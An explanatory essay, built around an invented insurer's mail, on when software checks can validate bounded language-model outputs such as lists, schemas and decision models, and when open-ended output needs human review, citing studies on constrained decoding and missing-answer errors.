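# Bounded AI choices and open-ended AI output: when automatic checks suffice and when people must review

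## Bounded and open-ended outputs, and what a check can show

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. Given the text so far, the program computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Organisations connect these models to other software, so a model's output can route a letter, fill a database row or go to a customer under the organisation's name. Whoever builds or approves such a system must decide which outputs the software may act on unaided and which a person must read first.

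That depends in part on how much freedom the model has. A bounded output is an answer that must come from a set fixed in advance, such as one of eight departments, yes or no, or a score from 1 to 5. An open-ended output is text, code or other content that the model composes freely. Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, put the difference in mathematical terms. An open-ended output is a sequence of tokens y₁, y₂, …, yₙ of any length n. The model builds it one token at a time, so the probability of the whole sequence, given an input x, is a product:

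p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, x)

For a bounded output, the model computes a score sᵢ for each answer in a finite list a₁, …, aₘ. It converts the scores into probabilities, exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₘ)), and returns the most probable answer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a round figure for illustration, an open-ended reply of 200 tokens can take 10¹⁰⁰⁰ forms, compared with eight for a choice of department.

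Rahmani and colleagues point out that the small space also limits the model, which can shift probability among the listed answers but cannot propose one that isn't listed. If a message belongs to none of the eight departments, the model will still wrongly return one of them.

### Forms that hold free values

Much commercial use falls between bounded and open-ended output. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) lists extracting records from documents among the most common uses of language models in working systems. The output is a form with named fields, but many fields hold values that nobody could list beforehand.

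A schema is a machine-readable description of the fields an output must have and the type of value each may hold. Developers often write schemas for JSON, a plain-text format that programs use to exchange records. *JSON Schema* (2026), a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), defines a schema as a list of rules that determines which JSON documents belong to a set. A program called a validator tests whether a given document belongs. The set can be large, and the loosest possible schema admits every JSON document.

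One record in Singh and colleagues' benchmark concerns whether the film directors Hal Ashby and Ciro Ippolito share a nationality. The schema requires a list of directors with their names and nationalities, followed by a true-or-false answer and a field for the reasoning. A validator can restrict the answer to two values, but it will accept any text as reasoning, whatever its length or relevance. Google's developer guide *Structured outputs* has a similar mixture in an example on spam, where the type of spam comes from a list of four and the reason is free text. Since one record can contain both bounded and open-ended outputs, a designer has to consider each field separately.

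### An insurer's incoming mail

In an invented example, an insurer receives 10,000 messages a month by post and email. For each message, it uses a language model to choose one of eight departments, extract seven fields, and draft a reply.

| Output | What the schema permits |
|---|---|
| Department | Motor claims, home claims, travel claims, liability claims, new policies, policy changes, billing or complaints |
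| Injury reported | Yes or no |
| Currency | Euro, pound or dollar |
| Policy number | Two letters and eight digits |
| Date of the incident | Any calendar date |
| Amount claimed | Any number |
| Invoice number | Any text |
| Sender's name | Any text |
| Draft reply | Any text |

That makes 10,000 choices of department, 70,000 field values and 10,000 reply letters a month. The department, the injury field and the currency are bounded outputs, while the reply letter is open-ended. The remaining fields hold free values, some of which must match a pattern. For example, a date field rejects "last Tuesday" but accepts any calendar date.

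Suppose a customer writes on 3 March that a pipe burst in her kitchen on 28 February. She attaches a plumber's invoice for €1,240 and asks whether her policy covers the ruined floor.

### Four questions about an output

Anyone deciding what to do with the model's output for this message has four separate questions to answer.

| Question | What can answer it | A failure in the burst-pipe case |
|---|---|---|
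| Can software read it? | A parser, the program that turns text into fields | The record breaks off halfway through |
| Does it have the permitted form? | A validator | The department is "plumbing" |
| Is it correct? | A reference answer, a rule or a test | The date of the incident is 3 March |
| Is it acceptable to act on? | A decision about consequences and authority | The draft rightly refuses to pay for the floor, but only a claims handler may refuse a claim |

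Software can determine from the output alone whether a response is readable and in the right form, and it makes sense to check this first. Singh and colleagues start with a program that parses a model's response and then tests it against the schema. A response that fails either step scores zero on the main measures of content. The program then compares the remaining records, value by value, with answers that reviewers had established from the source.

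A developer can also restrict the model so that its output rarely has the wrong form. OpenAI's *Structured outputs*, another developers' guide, describes an older "JSON mode", which ensures only that software can read the response, and a newer feature that makes the response follow the developer's schema. OpenAI lists exceptions for refusals and responses that hit the length limit. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* adds a minor exception, which is that the capitalization of a listed value may differ from the schema.

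Restricting output to a schema does not ensure that the values are correct. OpenAI warns developers that the outputs "can still contain mistakes", and Google tells them to validate the values in their own application. The restriction can also cause errors. According to OpenAI, the model always tries to fill the schema, so it may invent values when the input is unrelated to the schema. For example, a thank-you card to the insurer mentions no incident, but the schema requires a date of incident, so the model may invent one.

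An output is valid but wrong when it passes every rule on form but gives an incorrect answer or value. In an example from Singh and colleagues, the source text supports the occupations "country music artist" and "composer", but a model returns "American country music artist" and "composer", and every validator accepts the output. The problem is not rare, since the best of their 21 models matched only 83.0% of values exactly on text.

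Finding an error of this kind requires something to compare the output with, such as a reference answer, which is an answer known to be correct. Where one exists, scoring a bounded output is trivial, because two labels either match or differ. Scoring free values also requires deciding what counts as a match. On Singh and colleagues' main measure, "American film director" scores zero where the reference is "American", while a softer measure, based on shared words, gives it partial credit. A larger difficulty is that live cases seldom have reference answers, although test sets do. The insurer needs the model because nobody has yet established the right department for this morning's messages.

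Rules do work on live cases. A rule states a relation that any correct answer must satisfy, such as that the incident cannot be later than the letter, or that the amount claimed cannot exceed the invoice total. Most rules can expose errors but cannot confirm that an answer is right. If the model had returned 27 February for the burst pipe, the date would have satisfied the first rule but been wrong by a day. The remaining option is to test the output by trying it and observing the result, as a programmer does when running code that a model has written.

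Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, sorts checks by where their standard comes from and what a pass guarantees. A model's statement that it has checked its own work guarantees nothing. Passing a rule derived from the problem, a category in which Yin includes schemas, guarantees that the output follows the rule, and the typical failure is an output with the right format and the wrong content. A check can support a claim of correctness only if its standard is independent of the model, such as a known answer, a measurement or the result of running a program. Yin does not accept a second language model's answer as independent, because its errors may have the same causes as the first model's.

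This is a single author's proposal in a preprint, and the exact grades deserve some caution. When Yin had language models apply the scheme without seeing Yin's own classifications, their agreement with those classifications was moderate (a kappa of 0.43 to 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). No independent human raters have tried the scheme. Asking any vendor where the standard comes from is still useful.

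An output can also pass a check and still be incomplete. Yin separates correctness, meaning that every proposed answer satisfies the condition, from completeness, meaning that no answer is missing. In one of Yin's mathematical experiments, the system proposed a = 2 for a problem whose solutions were 0 and 2. Substituting 2 confirmed that it was a solution but could not reveal that 0 was missing. The insurer has the same problem when a customer attaches two invoices and the model extracts only one invoice number. A lookup confirms that this invoice exists but doesn't detect the other, which goes unpaid.

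Whether an output is acceptable to act on is a separate question from whether it is correct. The insurer may tolerate some wrong choices of department if a misdirected letter causes a day's delay, but still require a claims handler to sign every refusal, including those the model gets right. Acceptability depends on the consequences of an error and who has the authority to decide, which are facts about the organisation that no validator or answer key contains. Approval also does not establish correctness, since a manager can sign off a payment whose amount is wrong. Yin therefore distinguishes a record that someone authorised an action from evidence that an answer is true.

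### The size of the answer set and the ease of checking

A short list of options makes it easy for software to compare an answer with the right one, but the right one must already be known. The experiments in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) use only multiple choice, which allows correctness to be defined precisely, whereas in free text it may be partial, underspecified or hard to score automatically. That precision makes it easier to mark answers against a key, but it doesn't show that software can check bounded outputs without one.

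Nor does a hard task imply a hard check. Wei, in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law*, observes that some tasks are much easier to verify than to solve, with sudoku as an example. Filling in the grid may take an hour, and confirming a finished one means going through nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes. The number of possible answers and the difficulty of checking one vary separately, so all four combinations occur:

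| | Cheap or strong check | Weak check, or none at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded | Is this invoice number in the ledger? | Which diagnosis fits this patient? |
| Open-ended | A formal proof | A letter of advice |

The question of whether an invoice number is in the ledger has two possible answers, and a database lookup immediately gives the right one. The insurer should therefore use the lookup instead of the model for this question. But the lookup shows only whether the number is in the ledger, and the number may be listed under another customer's name.

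A doctor who picks one diagnosis from a list of twenty also gives a bounded answer, but cannot look up the right one when deciding. Only a later test or the course of the illness can confirm the diagnosis, and sometimes neither does. Yin places diagnosis, along with fact-checking and legal analysis, among the questions whose truth depends on an open world, for which no complete check exists. Partial checks are still possible. In a small study with fictional patients, Yin compared a model's diagnoses with the Alvarado score, an established scale for suspected appendicitis that combines eight findings. One patient's missing findings meant the score could be anywhere from 3 to 8. That range was too wide to support the model's definite diagnosis, so the check flagged it. The check showed that the evidence was insufficient, but it could not determine what the patient had.

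A formal proof is a mathematical argument written in a language precise enough for a computer to process. It can be any length, and a theorem may have countless proofs, but a checking program accepts a proof only if each step follows from the rules of logic, and it needs no reference proof for comparison. The weak point is the statement being proved. Yin describes a system built on Lean, a widely used proof checker, in which a language model also wrote the statements to be proved, and the checker could not test whether they expressed the intended problem.

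Automatic checks on a letter of advice are limited. Software can confirm that the draft to the burst-pipe customer quotes her policy number and stays under 300 words. It is much harder to confirm that the draft reads the policy's exclusion for gradual water damage correctly or mentions the deadline she needs to know about. Comparison with a reference letter is of limited help, because two good letters may hardly share a sentence, and a letter that is right on nine points can still do serious harm by getting the tenth wrong.

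For the insurer's outputs, too, having fewer possible values does not make an output easier to check. A policy number of two letters and eight digits has 67.6 billion possible values. If the insurer has 500,000 policies, a randomly garbled number has about one chance in 135,000 of matching one of them, so a lookup in the customer database will catch nearly every misreading of that kind. The lookup will miss a real number copied from the wrong place in the letter, such as a spouse's policy number, unless the software also compares the names. The department has only eight possible values, but no database holds the right one when the message arrives. The insurer learns of a mistake only if the wrong department sends the message back.

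## Turning a task into a set of permitted answers

Before writing a list of answers, a designer should find out which parts of the task need a model. Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (June 2026), an engineering account, describes a prototype built without this step. The system turned the log of an industrial shift into a summary for the next crew, a compliance dashboard and an audit trail. The model received the whole log and the schema in a single prompt and wrote the whole summary. Every summary was readable JSON, but none had content in all the required sections, and the engineers found no pattern in which sections were missing. A crew might see no pending tasks only because the model had left them out.

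The engineers then put every output field in a spreadsheet and asked whether its value already existed in the log. For over half the fields it did, including times, entry numbers and the severity levels that operators had assigned. Other fields needed interpretation, such as whether an issue was still active. The replacement works in four steps:

1. Ordinary code copies every value that already exists in the log.
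2. The model answers specific questions about each record, such as which section it belongs in, and attaches each answer to the record's entry number.
3. Code builds the summary from the original records and adds the model's answers. If the model has returned a different value for a copied field, the code keeps the original and logs the discrepancy.
4. The model links each conclusion to the records that support it. Microsoft describes this step as the least validated.

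At first, 47% of the new summaries had all their required content. Every failure came from a shift in which the operator had logged no system conditions, so a reader could not tell an uneventful shift from a software fault. The engineers changed the code to record what it had examined and that it had found nothing, and the figure rose to 73% and then 100%. They tested only 15 synthetic logs and measured whether the sections had content, not how often the model classified a record correctly.

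The insurer can copy less than Microsoft because its messages are mostly prose. But code can search a message for every string of two letters and eight digits and look each one up in the customer database. If it finds only one valid policy number, the model doesn't need to choose. If a customer mentions her own policy and her husband's, the model can choose between the two numbers. Code can also list every amount in a letter and its attachments, and the model can pick the one the customer is claiming. The model may pick the wrong amount, but it can't turn €1,240 into €1,420 by miscopying it. Each of these choices needs a "not stated" answer for messages like the thank-you card.

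The result is several small questions about each message. A decision model, which returns probabilities over answers supplied by the caller and writes no text, can answer them all in one request. One commercial example is TypeSafe AI's Jev, released on 15 September 2026 according to *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026). *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) tested whether questions in the same Jev request interfere with one another. Adding up to 128 unrelated yes/no questions changed the average probability of an answer by less than 0.0006, so splitting a task this way appears safe with Jev.

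### Options and their definitions

The options on a usable list each have a written definition, do not overlap, and together cover every case. They include "none of these" for a case that fits no other option and "not enough information" for a case that nobody could classify from the information given.

The insurer's eight departments fail this test on two messages. In one, a customer asks for a copy of all the personal data the insurer holds about her, which none of the eight handles. In the other, a driver sends a garage invoice for his damaged car and complains that nobody has answered him for six weeks, so his message fits both motor claims and complaints. The other seven departments each handle a subject, but complaints handles dissatisfaction, which can accompany any subject.

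Definitions help settle such cases, but models do not always follow them. Sun, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free*, took 1,200 questions with two options, each with a short name and a definition, and swapped the definitions. "Yes" could then mean "No human attention is warranted." A model that follows the definitions would return the other name to keep its decision. Instead, 76.9% of decisions flipped on Laya, an open-weight model, and 32.5% on Jev. When the options were called 0 and 1, the same swap flipped only 6.5% and 2.1%. *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (2026) reproduces the effect on open models and traces it to how the prompt presents the options.

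Neutral names are therefore an option for two-way questions, but they may reduce accuracy on longer lists. When Sun and colleagues replaced the names with letters on 683 questions with three to sixteen options, Laya's accuracy fell from 56.4% to 27.8%. For a list of departments, names whose ordinary meanings match their definitions are safer. If the new-policies team also handled renewals, the insurer should put renewals in the option's name as well as its definition.

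### When the right answer is missing

If the correct answer is missing from the list, a model that is forced to choose will return a valid but wrong answer. In *GLiDE*, Allahyar, White and colleagues (2026) describe this in their own decision models. The model scores 255 option codes, discards the scores for codes the caller has not used, and converts the rest into probabilities, so the listed options always share the full 100%.

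Suppose the insurer had a data-protection department, and the model gave it a probability of 90% for the request for personal data, with 6% for policy changes, 3% for complaints and 1% for the other departments combined. If the insurer removes that department from the permitted answers and the other scores keep their proportions, the model divides each remaining probability by 0.10, which gives policy changes 60%, complaints 30% and the rest 10%. The validator then accepts "policy changes", although no new evidence supports it.

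Experiments show the same false confidence. Munot (2026), in *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, removed every correct option from lists and gave the remaining options to three decision models: Jev, Liquid AI's d1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions. Jev and d1 answered every list, while Luna refused some. When the models answered, the average probability of the chosen option ranged from 0.49 to 0.87, depending on the model and the data. *When No Answer Is Correct* (2026) similarly reports that six models that answer questions about videos were barely less confident when the right answer was removed.

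Adding "none of the above" helps, but how much depends on how plausible the wrong options are. Munot tested models on lists in which no other option was right. The models chose "none of the above" for 93–100% of lists when the other options were drawn at random from elsewhere in the data. They chose it for 79–88% of lists when the questions were about encyclopaedia passages and kept their original wrong options. When asked which articles of the European Convention on Human Rights a case violated, they chose it for only 7–37% of lists.

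Language models that write text have the same weakness. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models groups of five questions about a passage, with one shared list of options for each group. They deleted the right answers to two of the five questions. The prompt allowed "none", yet the models still picked an option for 17–100% of the questions that had no right answer. When the researchers asked the same questions separately and listed "none of these" as an option, the range fell to 10–56%. But ten of the eleven models also chose "none of these" more often when the right answer was present, at rates of 9–27%. The models answered with little or no reasoning first, so these rates may overstate the errors of a model that has time to reason.

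Suppose 300 of the insurer's 10,000 monthly messages fit no department. Without a "none of these" option, the model sends all 300 to the wrong place. If it correctly chooses that option for 84% of them, as Jev did on the encyclopaedia questions, it still misdirects 48. If it does so for only 37%, Jev's rate on the legal cases, it misdirects 189. And if the model wrongly chooses "none of these" for 9% of the 9,700 ordinary messages, a clerk receives 873 that the model should have sorted. The insurer can't tell from published tests which of these rates it will get, so it has to measure both kinds of error on its own mail.

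Older experiments may explain why the rates vary so much. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, replaced the right answer to exam questions with "None of the above" and tested 28 models. Scores typically fell by 30–50%, but by much less in mathematics. The researchers suggest that a model can calculate the answer to a mathematics problem and then find that it isn't listed, whereas in a subject such as business ethics it has to compare the options. Wording also mattered. GPT-4o mini was right 49% of the time when the replacement stated that no option was correct, but 38% of the time when it read "Answer not found".

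Training on such questions raised the score of a small model, Llama 3 8B, from 28.5% to as much as 57.7% on questions where "none" was the right answer, but lowered it from 64.1% to about 55% on questions where "none" was wrong. Eltahir and colleagues found the same trade-off when they listed "none" as an option.

"None of these" and "not enough information" should be separate options because they call for different actions. Somebody has to handle the case by hand or revise the list when it lacks the right answer, and has to ask for the missing facts when the message is incomplete. If the two options were combined, the insurer might ask the customer who requested her personal data to repeat details she has already given.

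Zinner (2026), in *When to Use Jev (and Other Decision Models)*, tested this distinction on four newer decision models, with only 12 cases of each kind. All four identified every case with insufficient information. When the information was sufficient but the list lacked the right answer, two models identified all 12 cases, one identified 9 and one identified 4. In a separate test that asked only whether the information was sufficient, Jev classified it as sufficient in only 3 of the 120 cases where it was.

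Other models make the opposite mistake. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (Park, Pyun and Jo, 2026) used questions on social bias, about half of which have "undetermined" as the right answer. Llama 3.1 8B, also a small, older model, chose that answer only 13–27% of the time.

### Overlap, order and length

When options overlap, a model's probabilities can fail to show that more than one is correct. Munot asked the three decision models to choose every passage that helps to answer whether Maria Sharapova or Chanda Rubin is older. Two of the ten passages were needed, one for each date of birth. All three models gave Rubin's passage more than 90% and Sharapova's less than 10%. Across the datasets, the probabilities of the highest- and lowest-scoring correct options on a list differed by an average of 55 to 74 percentage points. The insurer might likewise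 see 93% for motor claims on the driver's message and no sign that the message was also a complaint.

When options are equally good, a model's choice can depend on their order. When Munot listed the same correct option five times, d1 and Luna picked the top copy in 76–98% of their answers, compared with 20% by chance. The effect was weaker for Jev and varied with the task. When one option was correct and nine were wrong, moving the correct option from first place to tenth changed accuracy by at most 4 percentage points for Jev and d1, but by 13 for Luna.

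General language models can be more sensitive to the order of the options. In *AnyJev Technical Report*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had eleven open models sort 300 bank enquiries into 20 categories, then reversed the order of the categories. The reversal changed 33% of the answers on average, compared with 18% on a task with two options.

Zhang and colleagues reduced the effect by asking each question 20 times. They moved every option along one place each time, so that it occupied every position once, and then averaged the logarithms of its probabilities. Suppose the score of option i in position j is cᵢ + bⱼ, where c depends on the option's content and b on its position. Over the full cycle, the position terms for every option add up to the same total, b₁ + b₂ + … + b₂₀, so they cancel when the options' averages are compared.

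Even after the averaging, reversing the list changed 14% of answers, so the effects of content and position are not as separate as the formula assumes. Accuracy still rose from 66.5% to 73.7%, but the method required 20 readings of each enquiry. The insurer could start with a smaller test by running a few hundred old messages with the list in both orders and reading those whose department changes. These are likely to include messages that fit two options.

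Jev loses little accuracy when the list of options is long. Rajput and colleagues started with two options, the right answer and its strongest rival, and added others until there were 255. Accuracy fell from 85.3% to 81.4% when most of the added options were unrelated to the subject, and by only 1.5 percentage points when the researchers added related labels first. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) also finds no steady rise in changed answers between four and ten options.

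The effect of adding an option depends largely on the option's meaning. On a set of bank enquiries, Rajput and colleagues found that one extra option changed Jev's first choice in 5–6% of cases, but in 15% when it paraphrased the leading wrong answer. An insurer that adds a department should therefore retest the whole list, including the unchanged options.

### The insurer's revised list

The insurer keeps its eight departments, writes a definition for each and adds the two ways out.

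| Permitted answer | Definition |
|---|---|
| Motor claims | Loss, damage or injury involving an insured vehicle, including claims by other drivers |
| Home claims | Loss or damage to an insured home or its contents, except on a trip |
| Travel claims | Illness, cancellation or loss of belongings on an insured trip |
| Liability claims | A demand that a customer pay for injury or damage, where no vehicle is involved |
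| New policies | A request for a quotation or a new policy |
| Policy changes | A change to an existing policy, or its renewal or cancellation |
| Billing | Premiums, refunds and methods of payment |
| Complaints | Dissatisfaction with the insurer's service, with no other request |
| None of these | The purpose is clear but fits no definition above |
| Not enough information | The message is too short, incomplete or illegible to show its purpose |

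Several definitions settle cases that the category names leave unclear. For example, a laptop stolen from a hotel room could be a home claim or a travel claim, and the table assigns it to travel.

The insurer also adds a separate yes/no question on whether the message complains about its service. The driver's message should now get "motor claims" and "yes", and code can open the claim and send a copy to complaints. The request for personal data should get "none of these" and go to a clerk. If the clerk sees many such requests, the insurer can add an option for them.

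Replacing the list with a yes/no question for every department would allow a message to have several, but this format was generally less accurate than a list in two studies. Munot compared the two formats on three models and three datasets, and the yes/no questions recovered the exact set of correct options less often in eight of the nine combinations. Rajput and colleagues found that Jev was right 8.7 percentage points less often when they took the option with the highest probability of "yes" as its answer than when they used an ordinary list. The extra question about complaints may also produce errors, so the insurer needs to test it, but one such question is easier to check than eight.

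### When a list discards too much

A list works well when the output triggers an action in software, but poorly when someone later needs the details that distinguish one case from another. Suppose the insurer adds a field for the cause of damage, with the options burst pipe, storm, fire, theft and other. A customer reports a burst pipe and mentions that the kitchen cupboard has smelled of damp since Christmas. "Burst pipe" is correct, but the smell may be evidence of gradual water damage, which the policy excludes. A claims handler who sees only the field could pay a claim that the policy doesn't cover.

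A "none of these" option would not help, because one of the listed options is right. A longer list would help only if somebody had foreseen the detail. The insurer can use the field to sort claims, as long as the original letter stays attached and the handler reads it before deciding. Microsoft's pipeline similarly keeps the raw log records. If the handler needs a summary of the letter, it has to be open-ended text, which allows only weaker checks.

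The same problem arises when the insurer wants to learn something it does not yet know. A yes/no field can show that 400 customers complained in March, but not that half of them were stuck on the same page of the website. A list of likely reasons would miss the page too, unless somebody already suspected it. The insurer has to read the complaints or have a model summarise them. It can then write the list.

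## Making the model keep to the permitted answers

Once the insurer has its list of ten answers, it has to get the model to return one of them. It can ask for one in the prompt, block every other answer while the model writes, or use a model that can only choose from the list.

### Asking in the prompt

The simplest method is to list the ten names and their definitions in the prompt and end with an instruction such as "Reply with exactly one of these names and nothing else." This makes a compliant reply more likely, but the model can still produce any token in its vocabulary. For the burst pipe, it may return "Home claims", but it may also return "Plumbing" or a paragraph with the right name at the end, and software that expects only one of the ten names can't use either of those.

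Instructions alone work much more reliably on some tasks than on others. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) tested three small open models (0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters) on synthetic problems, relying only on the prompt to get answers in JSON. On average, 61.5% of the outputs matched the schema, with 98.7% matching for puzzles about who holds which object and 33.0% for arithmetic. On a separate task, one of the models filled in 200 calendar records without a formatting error.

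Large hosted models follow instructions better than these, as Ray notes. But no prompt can guarantee the form of the output, so a system that relies on one needs a validator and a plan for any outputs that fail, such as asking the model again.

### Constrained decoding, one token at a time

Constrained decoding blocks, at each step of generation, every token that would break the required form. The program that runs the model does the blocking, and the model itself stays the same. Each step goes as follows:

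1. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary.
2. The program works out, from the schema and the text so far, which tokens could come next in a valid output.
3. It masks all the others, which means setting their probabilities to zero.
4. It divides the remaining probabilities by their total, so that they again add up to 100%.
5. It picks a token, adds it to the text and returns to the first step.

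If A is the set of permitted tokens and p(t) is the model's probability for token t, the new probability is

p′(t) = p(t) / (sum of p(u) over all tokens u in A) when t is in A, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the model is reading the burst-pipe letter and has reached the point in the record where the department belongs. The ten permitted names all begin with different words, so ten tokens are allowed. With invented probabilities, the step might look like this:

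| Next token | Model's probability | Permitted? | After masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plumbing | 45% | No | 0% |
| Home | 30% | Yes | 75% |
| Water | 10% | No | 0% |
| Policy | 6% | Yes | 15% |
| Billing | 2% | Yes | 5% |
| First words of the other seven names | 2% | Yes | 5% |
| Everything else | 5% | No | 0% |

The permitted tokens' probabilities added up to 40%, so the program divides each one by 0.40, which raises "Home" from 30% to 75%. After "Home", the program permits only "claims", and after "claims", only the closing quotation mark.

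The 60% that the program discarded here reflects a difference in wording, since "Plumbing" and "Home claims" describe the same letter. For the customer who requests her personal data, a large discarded share could mean that the list lacks the right department. Developers who can see the original probabilities should therefore log the discarded share.

Masking can also produce a wrong answer when the model gave the right one a higher probability, because the program looks only at the next token. Suppose a customer asks for a quotation for home insurance, and the permitted answers include "New policies" and "Home claims" but not "Home insurance". Without masking, the model would write "Home insurance" with a probability of 50%, "New policies" with 40% and "Home claims" with 1%. At the first step "Home" has 51% and "New" has 40%. Both can begin a permitted answer, so a program that picks the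 most probable token writes "Home". At the next step it must block "insurance", which leaves only "claims". The request goes to home claims, although the model gave "New policies" 40 times the probability. Listing the permitted names in the prompt makes this error less common, because the model is then less likely to begin a name that isn't on the list. Giving every option a one-token code removes the problem.

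The same procedure works for values too numerous to list. For a policy number, the program permits letters in the first two places, digits in the next eight and then only the closing quotation mark. The result will always have the format of a policy number, but the insurer may never have issued it. Masking also cannot ensure that the model finishes before the output reaches its length limit. If it does not, the record will be incomplete even though every token in it is valid.

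### What restriction can cost

Blocking tokens can change the answer as well as its form. Ray measured this by giving the three small models the same 1,000 problems twice, once with the prompt alone and once with constrained decoding and a schema that contained only the answer.

| Share of outputs | Prompt only | Constrained decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Match the schema | 61.5% | 100.0% |
| Contain the right answer | 19.7% | 11.0% |
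| Contain the right answer in a form software can use | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Valid but wrong | 49.5% | 88.9% |

The drop from 19.7% to 11.0% overstates the loss for software that needs a readable record. Many of the right answers under the prompt-only method came in malformed records, so usable right answers fell by only a percentage point, which may be due to chance. The more serious change is that wrong answers became harder to catch. A system could have detected the 38.5% of prompt-only outputs that failed validation and tried again. Almost no outputs failed under constrained decoding, so nearly nine in ten were wrong answers that a validator would accept.

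Ray's explanation is that a small model needs to write out intermediate steps, and a schema with room only for the answer prevents this. The arithmetic results are consistent with this explanation. Constrained decoding cut the share of right answers there from 32.2% to 5.3%, but about nine in ten of the right answers under the prompt-only method had come in outputs that software could not use, as would be expected if the models were writing their working where the JSON should have been.

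The calendar task gives stronger evidence of harm, because both methods produced valid records every time. Ray asked one model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to turn 200 meeting requests into records with a title, date, start time, duration, attendee and topic. With the prompt alone, 91.5% of the records were right, compared with 48.0% under constrained decoding. One request was for 30 minutes with Leo, and the model booked 180. All 104 failures under constrained decoding included a wrong duration, and 102 had no other error. That looks more like a specific fault in how the model filled in the duration under the restriction than a general loss of reasoning. A developer who compared only overall accuracy would not find it.

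Restricting answers lowers accuracy for some small models but not others. Ray defines the constraint tax as the baseline's accuracy minus the restricted method's accuracy, or zero if restriction helps. It was 11.9 and 20.0 percentage points for two Qwen models and zero for SmolLM2-1.7B, though the averages imply that SmolLM2 gained about 6 points. The program used to enforce the restriction affected SmolLM2's results but not the Qwen models'.

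The largest model in these tests, Qwen2.5-3B, still lost 15.3 points. Ray expects the loss to shrink in large models, which may need only a small part of their capacity to keep to a format, but this is a hypothesis. Three billion parameters is small compared with the models companies rent, so this study doesn't show whether the insurer's model would have a similar loss. The insurer can test this by running a few hundred old messages through its own model with and without the restriction and comparing the answers field by field.

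Ray's remedy is to let the model solve the problem freely and restrict only the final answer. The calendar figures don't test this properly, because Ray had code copy the prompt-only answers into the final record, so accuracy was bound to stay at 91.5%. This confirms that packaging an answer with code does no harm, but not that a model keeps its accuracy when it reasons first and then fills in a restricted form.

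The remedy is still sensible, because each token depends on the ones before it. A schema that puts a reasoning field before the answer lets the model work through the problem first. If the answer comes first, as in Singh and colleagues' record on the two film directors, the explanation comes too late to affect the answer, unless the model reasoned before starting the record.

### How a decision model chooses

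A decision model needs no mask over its vocabulary, because it has no way to write text. The published design of GLiDE, a family of models from the company Fastino, shows how this works. Its largest early version, GLiDE V1.2, started as Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary language model that gives a score to each of about 248,000 tokens. Allahyar and colleagues replaced that output with scores for 255 option codes. The model then answers a question as follows:

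1. Software puts the message, the question and the options into one prompt, labels each option with a code such as A, B or C, and ends the prompt with "Answer: (".
2. The prompt passes once through the model's 64 layers, which turn every token into a list of 5,120 numbers. The software keeps only the list for the last token, called h.
3. A table of weights W, with one row for each code, turns h into 255 scores, z = Wh.
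4. The software discards the scores for codes that the question doesn't use and converts the rest into probabilities.

Softmax, described earlier for bounded outputs, converts the scores to probabilities by dividing each option's exp(z) by the total for all the options. In the letter where a customer mentions her own policy and her husband's, the options are her policy number, his policy number and "not stated". Suppose their scores are 3, 1 and −1. Then exp(3) = 20.1, exp(1) = 2.7 and exp(−1) = 0.4, for a total of 23.2. Her number gets 87%, his gets 12% and "not stated" gets 2%, after rounding. An ordinary model would need another pass through its layers for every token of the chosen number, while GLiDE needs one pass in total.

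Allahyar and colleagues also changed which tokens the model can use as context. In an ordinary language model, each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so the model processes the letter before the question, and option A before option B. The researchers removed this restriction from 16 of the 64 layers, so the model can process the letter in light of the question and compare the options with each other. As a result, GLiDE can no longer generate text, because generation requires each token to be independent of the tokens after it.

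A model that cannot write cannot reason step by step before answering, so GLiDE's training used reasoning instead. A second version of the same base model, the teacher, answered each training question both directly and after written reasoning. GLiDE was trained on the teacher's probabilities, without the reasoning itself. If the teacher's direct answer had a probability of at least 80%, GLiDE learned from the direct probabilities. Otherwise, it learned from the average of the probabilities before and after reasoning. For instance, when the teacher gave home claims 60% at first and 90% after reasoning, the target was 75%.

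Training then balanced two aims. With p for GLiDE's probabilities, q for the target and y for the right answer, it minimised

−0.3 × log p(y) + 0.7 × D(q, p)

where D measures how far GLiDE's probabilities are from the target (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). The first term rewards the right answer. The second teaches the model how likely the other options are.

It is uncertain how much each change helped. In the makers' own comparison, removing the reading restriction raised a development score from 60.4 to 61.8, and training on the teachers' probabilities raised it to 62.6. Allahyar and colleagues acknowledge that both gains are small enough to have come from chance differences between training runs.

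When a request contains several questions, GLiDE answers each one separately, so its answers can contradict each other. For one message, it could choose "complaints" as the department but answer "no" to the question of whether the customer complains about the insurer's service. The insurer's code has to check for such contradictions.

### From Jev to the large providers

Jev's release in September 2026 made this kind of model widely known. Diogo Almeida, the founder of TypeSafe AI, had worked at OpenAI on methods that made language models follow instructions. Allahyar and colleagues trace the approach to smaller models such as GLiNER2 (2025), which also took their labels from the caller. Older classifiers usually needed training for each list of labels, whereas Jev accepts a new list with every request without further training. *Understanding Jev, the new model everyone is talking about*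 (Understanding AI, 2026) attributes Jev's range of uses to this difference.

A request to Jev contains a "state", such as a customer's message and account details, and one or more questions. The *Introduction* to TypeSafe AI's developer documentation describes three types of question. The answer to a Choice comes from a list, the answer to a Score places the state on a scale, and the answer to a Noul is the probability that a statement is true.

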